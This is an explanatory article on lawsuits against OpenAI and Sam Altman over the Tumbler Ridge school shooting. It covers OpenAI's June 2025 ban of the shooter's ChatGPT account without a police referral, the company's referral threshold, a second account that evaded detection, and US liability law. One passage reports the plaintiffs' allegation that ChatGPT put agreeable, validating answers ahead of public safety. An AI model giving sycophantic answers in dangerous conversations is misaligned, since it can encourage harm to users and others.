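# The lawsuits by Tumbler Ridge survivors against OpenAI and Sam Altman

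## The shooting and the lawsuits in outline

The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are civil cases against OpenAI, the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The plaintiffs are survivors of a school shooting in the Canadian province of British Columbia, relatives of people who died in it, and the province itself. They allege that OpenAI knew eight months before the shooting that a user was planning an attack, and that it could have prevented the attack by telling the police. OpenAI acknowledges that it banned the user's account in June 2025 and did not alert the police, but denies that its leaders neglected safety. The cases are at an early stage in a federal court in California. As of 6 December 2026, no court had found OpenAI or Altman liable.

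### The shooting

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town of about 2,400 people in northeastern British Columbia. Its secondary school had 191 students, in grades 7 to 12. On the afternoon of 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, an 18-year-old former student, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then drove to the school, about 1.5 kilometres away, and killed five students aged 12 or 13 and an educational assistant, Shannda Aviugana-Durand. Two other students survived gunshot wounds, one of them with a permanent brain injury. Officers of the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town, reached the school within two minutes of the first reports, according to British Columbia's premier, David Eby. Van Rootselaar fired at them and then killed herself. In all, 27 people needed treatment for injuries. It was Canada's deadliest school shooting since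 the École Polytechnique massacre in Montreal in 1989.

Published death tolls vary, mostly because some include the shooter. Van Rootselaar killed eight people, six of them children; a total of nine includes her. Some accounts are mistaken. Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents the plaintiffs, places all eight deaths at the school in a summary of its AI cases. Only two of the 27 people injured had gunshot wounds, but Legal Newsline's report on the first lawsuits described all 27 as wounded, which a reader could easily take to mean that they were shot.

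In a criminal case separate from the lawsuits, US authorities arrested James Cody Bryant, a 30-year-old from Bellingham, Washington, in October 2026 on a charge of conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors allege that he gave Van Rootselaar advice and money and agreed to broadcast the attack online. A verdict on Bryant would not decide whether OpenAI is liable. The RCMP is still investigating the motive for the attack.

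### How the litigation grew

Plaintiffs filed the first seven suits (the April suits) on 29 April 2026, eleven weeks after the shooting. They were injured survivors and victims' families, including the mother of a girl who died and a 12-year-old student who survived being shot, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Edelson PC lists their claims as wrongful death, negligence, product liability, aiding and abetting, and breaches of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices.

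The plaintiffs asked for an unspecified amount in damages for wrongful death, and for punitive damages, which punish a defendant and are added to compensation for the loss. They also want the court to change how OpenAI runs its product. Legal Newsline reported that they seek orders requiring the company to stop people from re-registering after a ban for violent misuse, to refer users it has flagged for potential violence to the police, and to reprogram ChatGPT so that it no longer puts agreeable, validating answers ahead of public safety in conversations that carry a serious risk of harm.

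OpenAI said at the time that it had a "zero tolerance" policy on the use of its tools to assist violence and had already strengthened its safeguards, according to Michigan Public (2026). In the week before the suits, Altman had apologised in a public letter to the town for the failure to alert the police. He thereby conceded that nobody at OpenAI had called them, but left open whether the law required a call and whether one would have changed anything.

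On 2 September thirty more people sued (the September suits), bringing the total to 37. They are students and staff who were in the school during the attack, including its principal. John Rice, one of their lawyers, said in a statement that they had witnessed violence and "emergency life-saving efforts rarely seen outside of a theatre of war" (paNOW, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, 2026). These plaintiffs also want damages, along with all of OpenAI's internal documents on its decision not to inform the police. The New York Times (2026) called the September suits a significant expansion of the fight the families began in April, which seems right because the group now extends well beyond the bereaved and the people Van Rootselaar shot.

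The next day, Eby blamed OpenAI for the timing of the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, in which a neutral third party helps the two sides seek a settlement. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026) reports that he called this disgraceful and said the province meant to join the litigation as long as doing so did not get in the families' way. Eby was not a neutral observer, since his government sued the company less than three weeks later.

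On 18 September, Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI had responded to the lawsuits by filing dozens of motions to dismiss them, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Three days later, the province announced its own suit in the same California court, as Weichel (2026) describes in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

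By mid-November the number of lawsuits had reached 41, four more than in early September. British Columbia brought one of the four, if the total includes its case. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* described the province as the latest party to sue. It is unclear who brought the other three lawsuits.

### Separate cases before one judge

Thirty later plaintiffs each filed their own lawsuit, so there is no single case for them to have joined. News reports often use "joined" loosely to describe later plaintiffs. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, for instance, describes the thirty as joining a legal action and expanding "the case" to 37 claims.

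The plaintiffs have brought individual claims rather than a class action. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, a judge has to approve the group, and the result generally binds every member who has not opted out. Here, each plaintiff has to show how OpenAI's conduct harmed them, and the harm differs greatly between a parent who lost a child and a teacher who survived without a gunshot wound. One plaintiff could settle or lose while the others continue. Because the claims are individual, OpenAI also needed dozens of motions to make largely the same argument.

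Two law firms, Edelson PC of San Francisco and Rice Parsons Leoni and Elliott of Vancouver, represent the survivors and families. Edelson specializes in suing AI companies and works on contingency, so clients pay nothing unless they win. In August 2025 it filed what it describes as the first wrongful death suit against OpenAI, for the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. Reports differ over which firm filed the Tumbler Ridge suits. Legal Newsline credits Edelson with the April ones, and Weichel credits the Vancouver firm with dozens, but lawyers from both firms represent the April plaintiffs, and both firms have spoken for the September plaintiffs. The firms' public statements are advocacy, as are OpenAI's.

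The plaintiffs are suing Altman personally and OpenAI, which is legally a group of affiliated companies. A court could find the company liable and clear Altman. To hold him liable, the plaintiffs need facts about what he himself did or approved.

The lawsuits are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the federal trial court for the region that includes San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release, over OpenAI's objection and with some redactions, of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The ruling concerned sealing, which means keeping court documents from the public, and did not decide whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

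### How to read a complaint

Most of what the public has heard about OpenAI's internal decisions comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. In a complaint, the plaintiff gives a version of events, names the legal wrongs and tells the court what remedy they want. A lawyer who signs one in federal court certifies that its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will once the two sides have exchanged documents. This is a real but weak check, because no judge or jury has tested the claims and the other side has not yet responded. Rice was careful about this, telling reporters that his clients want justice "if the allegations of fact are proven true in court".

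Some allegations carry the further qualification "on information and belief". This means the plaintiff has no first-hand knowledge of the fact but believes it based on other things they have learned. Plaintiffs often use the phrase when any proof would be in the defendant's files.

OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) quotes a key passage from the complaint of Deidre Rushlow, who teaches seventh grade at the school. Rushlow alleges that OpenAI's trained threat assessors urged the company to contact the RCMP, but that someone else made the decision. She alleges, on information and belief, that it was made by Chris Lehane, who heads the company's global affairs team (which handles public policy, political relations and public relations), "or by someone in his chain of command", and that Altman ratified it. The "or" indicates that Rushlow and her lawyers do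 not know who decided. They infer it from a broader allegation, that Lehane and Altman approve decisions on whether to take safety concerns to the police. If OpenAI does work that way, somebody in that line probably approved this decision too, but otherwise the inference fails. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, has called it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original decision.

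For now, though, Kwon's denial may matter less than one would expect because of how American courts handle a motion to dismiss, which is a defendant's request that the court end a case before the sides exchange evidence or hold a trial. When the defendant argues that the complaint describes no legal wrong, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, even if the defendant denies them. The judge reads them in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy.

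The US Supreme Court limited this generosity in two decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). The allegations must make the claim plausible, which is more than conceivable but need not be probable. A judge can disregard bare conclusions. *Iqbal* is more relevant here because it also concerned people at the top of an organisation. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani man whom US authorities had detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, alleged that the attorney general and the director of the FBI had personally approved his harsh treatment because of his religion, race or national origin. The Court declined to assume that this accusation was true and held that he had not alleged enough facts to make it plausible.

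An allegation that Altman ratified a decision could meet the same objection if nothing else supported it, but Rushlow also alleges a general practice that gives it some support. The federal appeals court for California also allows plaintiffs to plead on information and belief when the facts are peculiarly in the defendant's possession or when other facts make the inference of wrongdoing plausible. OpenAI's internal deliberations seem to fit the first condition, though Corley must decide whether that is enough.

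The assumption that a complaint's allegations are true matters much less for OpenAI's argument reported in September, which was about where the cases belong. On that question, a judge can look at evidence outside the complaint, such as where the witnesses and records are. A judge can also grant a motion to dismiss only in part. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a proposed class action over copyright, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the Motions to Dismiss*. Judges also often let plaintiffs rewrite a complaint that falls short.

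If Corley let some or all of the claims proceed, she would be finding only that the plaintiffs' allegations, if true, could entitle them to a remedy. Headlines might well report this as a loss for OpenAI, and in a narrow sense it would be, but the plaintiffs would still have to prove their case. In an American civil trial, that ordinarily means persuading a jury that their allegations are more likely true than not. If California law governs, punitive damages would require the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud.

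## How OpenAI handled the shooter's account

OpenAI has admitted much of what the plaintiffs allege about June 2025. It agrees that its software flagged Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, that employees reviewed it and considered reporting her to the police, and that the company banned the account without doing so. It also acknowledges that she had a second account, which it found only after the shooting. It has said much less about who argued for reporting her and who decided against it, so the public has to rely on unnamed sources and the complaints for those details.

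| When | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Software flags the first account | OpenAI admits it |
| June 2025 | Employees review the account and consider a referral | OpenAI admits it |
| June 2025 | About a dozen employees debate the case, and some urge leaders to tell the police | Press report, from unnamed sources |
| June 2025 | The investigators find a credible threat and recommend calling the RCMP | Allegation in the complaints |
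| June 2025 | The global affairs team overrules them | Allegation in the complaints; OpenAI denies that its head was involved |
| June 2025 | OpenAI bans the account and makes no referral | OpenAI admits it |
| Before the shooting | Van Rootselaar uses a second account, and OpenAI does not notice | OpenAI admits it |
| 11 February 2026 | OpenAI meets British Columbia officials and does not mention its concerns | Statement by the province |
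| 12 February 2026 | OpenAI asks the province how to reach the RCMP and begins contacting the police | Statement by the province and press report; the RCMP confirms contact after the shooting |

### The flag and the review

Social media users can see and report a disturbing post, but almost nobody outside OpenAI can see a ChatGPT conversation, as Mother Jones pointed out in April 2026. Software therefore detected the shooter's account first. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that this software scans for misuse, including activity that may further violence. Unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) said that over several days Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence.

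One of the April suits, filed on behalf of the injured student Maya Gebala, alleges that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", OPB reported. If that is OpenAI's own label, the word "planning" is awkward for the company, which says it found no credible and imminent planning. But the software could presumably apply the same label to talk of violence without any plan.

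OpenAI gave its fullest explanation in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister of artificial intelligence and digital innovation. In it, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that the account went from the automated system to human reviewers, who considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the account warranted a referral. OpenAI decided that the user had broken the policies but that the account did not warrant a referral.

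O'Leary qualified the second answer by writing that OpenAI had based it on what it could see at the time. The reviewers could read the chats, but they probably would not have known, for example, about Van Rootselaar's history with the local police unless she had mentioned it. It is unclear whether they knew she was 17 or gave her age any weight. O'Leary did not mention Van Rootselaar's age when explaining the decision, but she did list "unique considerations for youth" among the matters on which OpenAI would welcome work with the Canadian government.

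### What "credible and imminent" required

OpenAI reports a user to the police only if the case meets its referral threshold. O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold". An OpenAI spokeswoman described the threshold slightly differently to the Journal, as a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. "Risk" is broader than "planning", since a person can be dangerous without having planned anything.

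Both descriptions date from after the shooting. The text closest in date to the ban is a policy summary that OpenAI posted two months later, in August 2025, and that Mother Jones quotes. Under that policy, human reviewers had to find "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" before OpenAI could refer a case. The passage did not include the word "credible", and it said only that OpenAI "may refer" such a case, so the company could choose not to refer one that qualified. The exact wording of the internal rule in June is still unclear.

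OpenAI's explanations to Solomon and the Journal did not define "credible" or "imminent". In ordinary use, a threat is credible if there is good reason to think the person means it and could carry it out, and imminent if the violence is likely to happen soon. A rule that requires both would not lead to a report about a man who owns a rifle, names a workplace and explains his grudge but gives no date, even though he may be a credible threat. Nor would it lead to a report about someone who types in a rage that he will blow up his office this afternoon, but has no explosives and calms down a minute later, because his threat may be imminent but not credible.

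This could matter a great deal in the lawsuits. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's reviewers decided the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". Even if they did, OpenAI could truthfully say that the case fell short of its threshold, because a credible threat with no sign of when it might be carried out would pass one test and fail the other. The plaintiffs could answer that it is unreasonable for a company's rule to let it keep quiet about a credible threat of mass murder because the user has not given a date. If the rule was careless, having followed it would not be much of a defence for OpenAI.

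The attack came eight months after the June review, but that is only weak evidence that it was not imminent in June. People postpone plans, and the reviewers had to judge the danger from the information they had, without knowing how long this user would wait.

O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had since loosened its referral criteria because someone could pose an imminent danger without telling ChatGPT whom they meant to attack, how or when. This suggests that the older criteria depended heavily on such details, which may be why the case fell below the threshold. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned a date or a school, reviewers applying the criteria strictly might have decided against a referral even if they were worried about her. This is an inference, because O'Leary did not say which details were missing.

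OpenAI also gave the Journal reasons for setting a high bar for referring users to police. It said it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a person and their family. Those are real concerns about a referral policy as a whole, but they don't show whether anyone weighed them properly in this case.

### Two versions of the internal debate

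The Journal's sources said about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some took the chats as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged leaders to alert Canadian law enforcement, but the leaders decided not to.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, which reviews accounts flagged for possible violence, recommended that the company alert the RCMP. They allege that the global affairs team overruled the recommendation.

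Both versions could be true if the employees who wanted to call the police were the trained investigators and the rest of the dozen came from other departments. The investigators may also have disagreed among themselves, in which case the complaints overstate how united they were. A recommendation from the company's own specialists would be stronger evidence that OpenAI understood the danger than a split among a dozen people whose jobs we don't know. Even the Journal's version is damaging, since it means that some of the employees involved saw a threat to real people and said so at the time.

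The two versions support each other less than it might seem. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed the complaints months after the Journal published its report, so the overlap may come from the report. The complaints add details the Journal did not report, such as which team made the recommendation, but the plaintiffs have yet to prove them.

Jason Kwon has also denied that political or public relations concerns played a part. In the statement OPB quoted, he did not deny that the investigators had recommended calling the police. He also did not say who made the decision, though he said the investigators and the legal department both report to him.

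OpenAI's descriptions of its process leave it unclear who had the authority to decide whether to refer a user to law enforcement. The company told the Journal that human reviewers can do so when they find an imminent risk of serious physical harm. If reviewers could do that on their own in June 2025, it is odd that employees had to urge leaders to act. Hard cases may have gone to more senior people, or the practice may have differed from the description.

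Fortune (2026) attributed the decision to the group of staffers, whereas the Journal had attributed it to OpenAI's leaders. Mother Jones wrote that OpenAI had later confirmed the sequence of events the Journal reported, but O'Leary's letter to Solomon confirmed only part of it. She acknowledged the flag, the human review, the ban and the lack of a referral, but did not mention a debate or any employee who wanted to call the police.

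The Journal's headline also caused confusion, because readers could take "raised alarms" to mean that employees had warned the authorities. According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack* (2026), Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the RCMP called the headline "somewhat misleading" and stressed that OpenAI had flagged the account internally but had not told the police about it until after the shooting.

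### The ban and the second account

OpenAI could ban an account for breaking its usage policies, a much lower bar than the one for a referral. 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* reports the company's statement that it had considered a referral and that the activity did not meet the threshold. The outcome was therefore consistent with OpenAI's rules as the company describes them. But banning the account without a referral had a clear weakness, because it removed the account through which OpenAI had noticed Van Rootselaar and left nobody outside the company aware that there was anything to watch for.

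An anonymous Canadian law enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit the company's risk by sending the user to another chatbot. The magazine did not say that the source had inside knowledge of OpenAI's decision. (The magazine's parent organisation is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article disclosed.) A simpler explanation is that OpenAI did not want to keep serving someone who was using its chatbot to describe shootings. That would explain the ban, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI should also have called the police.

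Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account. According to O'Leary, OpenAI already had a system meant to catch people who return after a ban, including those banned for violent activities. The system failed to catch her, and OpenAI discovered the second account only after her name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

O'Leary did not explain the failure, and Mother Jones reported in April that it was still unclear why the second account had escaped detection or how Van Rootselaar had used it. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported only that she had "somehow" evaded the system. A threat assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often work around bans on digital platforms, and described one person who had sent threatening material to victims from at least ten email accounts.

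If the shooter's name was enough for OpenAI to find her second account, the account probably contained her name or something else that connected it to her, and an automated check of the same details might have found the match months earlier. However, employees searching by hand for one named person after a massacre can look at far more than software that screens every new registration. They may also have had information from news reports that OpenAI had lacked earlier.

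OpenAI's software for detecting talk of violence may also have failed. It was supposed to cover every account, but OpenAI says it did not know of the second account until after the shooting, which implies that no reviewer had recognised it as hers. The chats on it may have been harmless, the software may have missed alarming ones, or it may have flagged them to a reviewer who didn't make the connection. O'Leary promised both better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds for flagging violence, so OpenAI evidently thought both systems needed attention.

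### What OpenAI disclosed after the shooting

On 11 February, the day after the attack, OpenAI representatives met a British Columbia government official. Global News reported that the two sides had arranged the meeting earlier to discuss opening an OpenAI office in Canada. According to the province's account in The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI did not mention its concerns about the shooter's use of ChatGPT. The next day, it asked the province for the RCMP's contact information.

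The silence at that meeting looks bad, but its meaning depends on what the people in the room knew. They may have been unaware of the account, or OpenAI may have wanted to tell the police before anyone else. They may also have known and kept quiet to protect the company. The request for contact details suggests that OpenAI had no ready way to reach the national police of a country where it had many users. In a letter two weeks later, O'Leary promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement.

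OpenAI later said it had "proactively" reached out to the RCMP, which is accurate but incomplete. The company began contacting the police two days after the attack, according to a CBC report that Mother Jones cites, but the public learned about the account from the Journal on 20 February. Eby called the reports "profoundly disturbing" and said the police were pursuing orders to preserve potential evidence held by digital companies, including AI companies.

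Four days later, OpenAI representatives met Solomon and other federal ministers, and O'Leary's letter followed on 26 February. She wrote that, under its revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to the police "if it were discovered today". This is probably the letter's most important sentence for the lawsuits. It means that OpenAI now thinks an account like this one should be reported, although it is not an admission that the original decision broke the old rules.

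It is less clear when OpenAI loosened its referral criteria. O'Leary wrote that the company had brought in outside experts to help refine them "several months ago", which would put at least some of the work before the shooting. Mother Jones described the changes as coming after it. If the looser criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have reviewed the accounts it had already banned and might have referred the shooter's in time. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had attempted such a review. The date could also matter in court, because the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using safety measures adopted after an injury to prove negligence, but not measures adopted before it.

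Altman promised Eby and the town's mayor, Darryl Krakowka, a public apology about a month before Tumbler RidgeLines (2026), a local news site, published it on 24 April. Altman wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" to the account OpenAI had banned in June. He said that he, Krakowka and Eby had agreed that an apology was necessary but that the community also needed time to grieve. He did not discuss the threshold, the internal debate or the second account, and a spokesperson declined to add anything to the letter, Fortune reported. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

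The letter's legal weight may depend on where a court hears the cases. British Columbia's Apology Act prevents a court from treating an apology as an admission of fault. The federal rules of evidence that apply in California have no such general protection. Even in California, the letter would mostly prove something OpenAI already admits.

Since then, OpenAI has resisted several demands for records. Weichel reported that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said in September that the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history. In October, OpenAI asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The December ruling that CP24 reported will make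 the conversations with ChatGPT public, so outsiders will be able to judge how threatening they were. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal messages from June 2025 to learn who wanted to call the RCMP and who said no.

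## The thirty new plaintiffs and what they allege about OpenAI's executives

The plaintiffs in the September suits allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone working under him overruled the investigators who wanted to call the RCMP, and that Sam Altman approved the decision. OpenAI denies that Lehane took part. Under California law, whether OpenAI can be made to pay punitive damages depends partly on how senior the decision-maker was, and Altman's personal liability depends on what he himself knew and did.

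### The students and staff who sued

The thirty new plaintiffs are students, teachers and a principal who were in Tumbler Ridge Secondary School during the attack. *OpenAI, Sam Altman face new lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (McIntyre, 2026) noted that none of them had been shot. The April plaintiffs were victims' families and people with severe physical injuries. Energeticcity.ca (2026) reported that they included 12-year-old Maya Gebala, whom Van Rootselaar shot in the head, and the father of Abel Mwansa Jr., who was also 12 and died.

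The plaintiffs' lawyers call the September group "injured and traumatized". That is compatible with McIntyre's description, since people can hurt themselves while escaping and a psychiatric condition can count as an injury. But for many of the thirty, the main harm probably came from what they saw and feared, and whether they can be compensated for it will depend on the legal rules about duty and emotional harm.

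Deidre Rushlow teaches grade 7 English and humanities. In a statement quoted by The Canadian Press, she said she had sent her students to the library with her educational assistant, and could not have known that "they were living their final moments". Police have said that most of the shootings at the school took place in the library. Rushlow also said that she and her colleagues shielded children with their bodies.

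A grade 10 student, whose name the lawyers withheld, hid in a small storage closet, where other students armed themselves with kitchen knives and heavy tools in case the shooter came in. He said he watched his teacher perform CPR on a victim for 45 minutes and had to step over a victim's body during the evacuation. The plaintiffs also include siblings who were apart during the attack and each feared the other was dead, and a teacher who was in the same classroom as her nephew.

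These accounts came from the plaintiffs' law firm, which naturally chose ones that would move people. But OpenAI has little reason to dispute them, because they concern how much harm the plaintiffs suffered, and the parties mainly disagree about whether OpenAI is responsible for that harm.

In her statement, Rushlow also asked whether her students had died so that OpenAI "could get to an IPO", meaning a first sale of its shares to the public. She offered no evidence that a share sale influenced the decision in June 2025. According to OPB, the complaints allege a broader motive, that executives put the company's public image ahead of public safety.

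### What changed between April and September

The September suits accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, as the April suits did, although McIntyre described the accusation as an addition to the earlier claims. Energeticcity.ca reported it on 29 April, the day of the first filings, and Edelson PC lists it among the claims in the April suits. Aiding and abetting here means knowingly helping someone commit a wrong, which is a more serious charge than failing to stop them.

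The September suits alleged more facts than the April ones. The April plaintiffs had already accused OpenAI of failing to notify the police. The September plaintiffs added an account of which department had blocked a referral and why, and named two executives in that account.

McIntyre reported that Edelson had filed three suits on 2 September and planned thirty in total, but OPB reported thirty filings that day. McIntyre's briefing appeared at about noon in California, so the lawyers may have filed the rest later in the day.

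### The alleged path from the investigators to Altman

The evidence is stronger for some steps in the plaintiffs' account than for others. The table lists each allegation with the reply Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, gave in his statements of 2 September.

| Step | Plaintiffs' allegation | Kwon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | The Intelligence and Investigations team found a credible threat and urged OpenAI to contact the RCMP | No direct reply |
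| Usual practice | Lehane and Altman approve decisions on whether to refer safety concerns to the police | The investigators and the legal department report to Kwon, and the investigators do not report to Lehane "in any way" |
| Refusal | Lehane, or someone in his chain of command, made the decision (on information and belief) | Lehane had no part in the original decision |
| Ratification | Altman ratified the decision (on information and belief) | No direct reply |
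| Motive | Executives put OpenAI's image ahead of public safety | Political and public relations factors played no part |

In the part of her complaint that OPB quotes, Rushlow states as fact that the investigators urged OpenAI to contact the RCMP. She adds the qualifier "on information and belief" in the next sentence, which is about Lehane and Altman. So the plaintiffs seem more certain about what the investigators wanted than about who refused them.

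According to the complaints, as quoted by OPB, the investigators concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people". The law firm's press statement, which appears in CJDC-TV's *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors launch 30 new lawsuits against tech company OpenAI*, says the safety team had identified "a credible threat of imminent gun violence". The word "imminent" matters because a threat that the investigators judged both credible and imminent would have met OpenAI's own referral threshold.

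John Rice, the plaintiffs' lead Canadian lawyer, was more careful in the same press campaign. He called the attack predictable "based on what we understand the shooter to have discussed with ChatGPT". His clients were still asking for the chat history, so the lawyers had probably not read all of it when they wrote the complaints.

The inference about Lehane and Altman depends on the alleged practice of approving referrals, but OPB mentions no email, meeting record or witness showing that this practice existed. OPB interviewed Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. He criticised the lack of independent oversight of AI companies, but the comments OPB published are not about Lehane, Altman or the decision in June 2025.

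Lehane's reputation may make the allegation easier to believe, but it isn't evidence that he saw the investigations team's file on the ChatGPT account. He is a veteran political strategist, and Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight* describes how OpenAI's dealings with politicians became more combative under him. His predecessor, Anna Makanju, had led what the article calls a "charm offensive" with policymakers. A friend and former colleague described Lehane as someone who would rather oppose regulation openly than tell people what they want to hear.

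Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead American lawyer, told OPB that Lehane was focused on the political and public relations fallout "if this becomes public". It isn't obvious why that concern would be a reason not to call the police. A discreet call to the RCMP might have attracted no attention, whereas keeping quiet about someone who went on to kill would badly damage the company's image. But OpenAI may have worried about news reports that it had read a teenager's private conversations and sent the police to her door over nothing. People who think a risk is small may worry more about the embarrassment of a false alarm. The plaintiffs' theory is therefore plausible, but they will need messages or testimony to show that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

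### What Kwon denied

Kwon responded in a social media post and in an emailed statement that OPB quoted. He accused one of the plaintiffs' lawyers of making false claims about OpenAI's teams and about "individuals who were not involved in the process", giving Lehane as an example. Kwon also said it was "completely untrue" that the people making these decisions do not prioritise safety.

He then said that the investigators and the legal department, which both report to him, set the standards for referrals and apply them to difficult cases. He said they try to spot signs of violence while protecting users' privacy, and that experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement help shape the policies. According to The Canadian Press, he wrote that people, rather than automated systems, make the hardest decisions, under standards meant "to minimize discretion". He conceded that their judgement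 "is not infallible".

The two news reports differ on one phrase. OPB says the teams "work hard to define standards and processes" for reporting cases to the police. The Canadian Press says they use "hard-to-define standards and processes", which sounds like an admission that nobody could say what the rules were. OPB's wording is probably right, since it fits much better with Kwon's claim that the standards limit discretion.

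Kwon's statement about Lehane's role is currently stronger evidence than the complaint. Kwon oversees the investigators and should know who took part in the decision, while the plaintiffs acknowledge that they are inferring Lehane's role. But Kwon has an obvious interest in defending his company and staff, and he was not under oath. Lawyers could question him under oath if the cases go forward.

Kwon's denial also leaves some of the plaintiffs' allegations open. Even if the investigators reported to him, they could still have needed another department's consent before calling the police, as the plaintiffs allege. Clearing Lehane does not clear his staff, and the plaintiffs allege that one of them may have made the decision. Kwon's denial that public relations played any part counts against that allegation, but it addresses the reasons for the decision, not who made it. In the published statements,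 he did not address the claim that Altman ratified the decision.

If Kwon is right about the reporting lines, his own part of the company may be responsible for the decision. Either the investigators decided themselves, which would contradict the claim that they recommended a referral, or someone with authority over them did. Kwon did not say whether he was consulted.

### When Altman would be personally liable

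The plaintiffs do not need to prove anything about Lehane or Altman to win ordinary compensation from OpenAI. An employer is generally liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work, whether the employee is a reviewer or the chief executive. If OpenAI had a legal duty to call the police, and its failure to do so caused the plaintiffs' injuries, the company would owe them compensation.

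Under California law, Altman is not personally liable for any wrongs OpenAI commits just because he runs the company, but he can be liable for his own. The leading case is *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). After a burglary, a woman installed extra outdoor lights at her Los Angeles condominium. The board of the owners' association ordered her to stop using them, and an intruder attacked and robbed her on the first night without them. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the individual board members as well as the association.

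Under *Frances T.*, a director can be personally liable for authorising, directing or taking part in the harmful conduct. A director can also be liable for negligently failing to deal with a danger that he or she knew or should have known about and had the power to address. The plaintiff must show that a reasonably careful person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. Courts apply similar principles to corporate officers such as Altman.

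The timing of the alleged ratification matters, because ratifying usually means approving something after someone else has done it. If Altman learned in June 2025 that investigators wanted to call the police, and backed the refusal, the plaintiffs would have a fairly direct claim that he took part. If he found out that autumn and let the decision stand, they could argue that he still had time to order a call. If he first heard of the account after the shooting, nothing he approved could have contributed to it. The passage OPB quotes from Rushlow's complaint gives no date for the ratification.

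OpenAI could argue that it is implausible for the chief executive of a company with hundreds of millions of users to have decided what to do about a single account. That argument is good if referrals were routine, but much weaker if, as The Wall Street Journal reported, about a dozen employees debated this case and some urged their leaders to contact the police. Altman's apology does little to settle whether he was involved. He wrote that "we" did not alert law enforcement, which acknowledges the company's failure without revealing when he knew about it.

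Lehane is not currently a defendant, so a court could not order him to pay damages in these cases. The plaintiffs can still rely on his conduct in their claims against OpenAI and seek his testimony. They could also ask the judge for permission to add him as a defendant. Their lawyers may have left him out because they have too few facts about his role, or because suing him would add little to what they could collect from the company.

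### Punitive damages against OpenAI

The allegations about executives could matter most for punitive damages. Rice said his clients want "historic" compensatory and punitive damages to punish OpenAI and deter other technology companies from similar conduct, according to Tumbler RidgeLines' *Thirty more lawsuits against OpenAI*.

The requirement of malice, oppression or fraud comes from section 3294 of California's Civil Code. Malice covers intent to hurt someone, and also "despicable conduct" by a person who wilfully and consciously disregards the rights or safety of others. In the second case, the person must have known that harm was a probable result and deliberately failed to prevent it, so carelessness is not enough, however serious the consequences.

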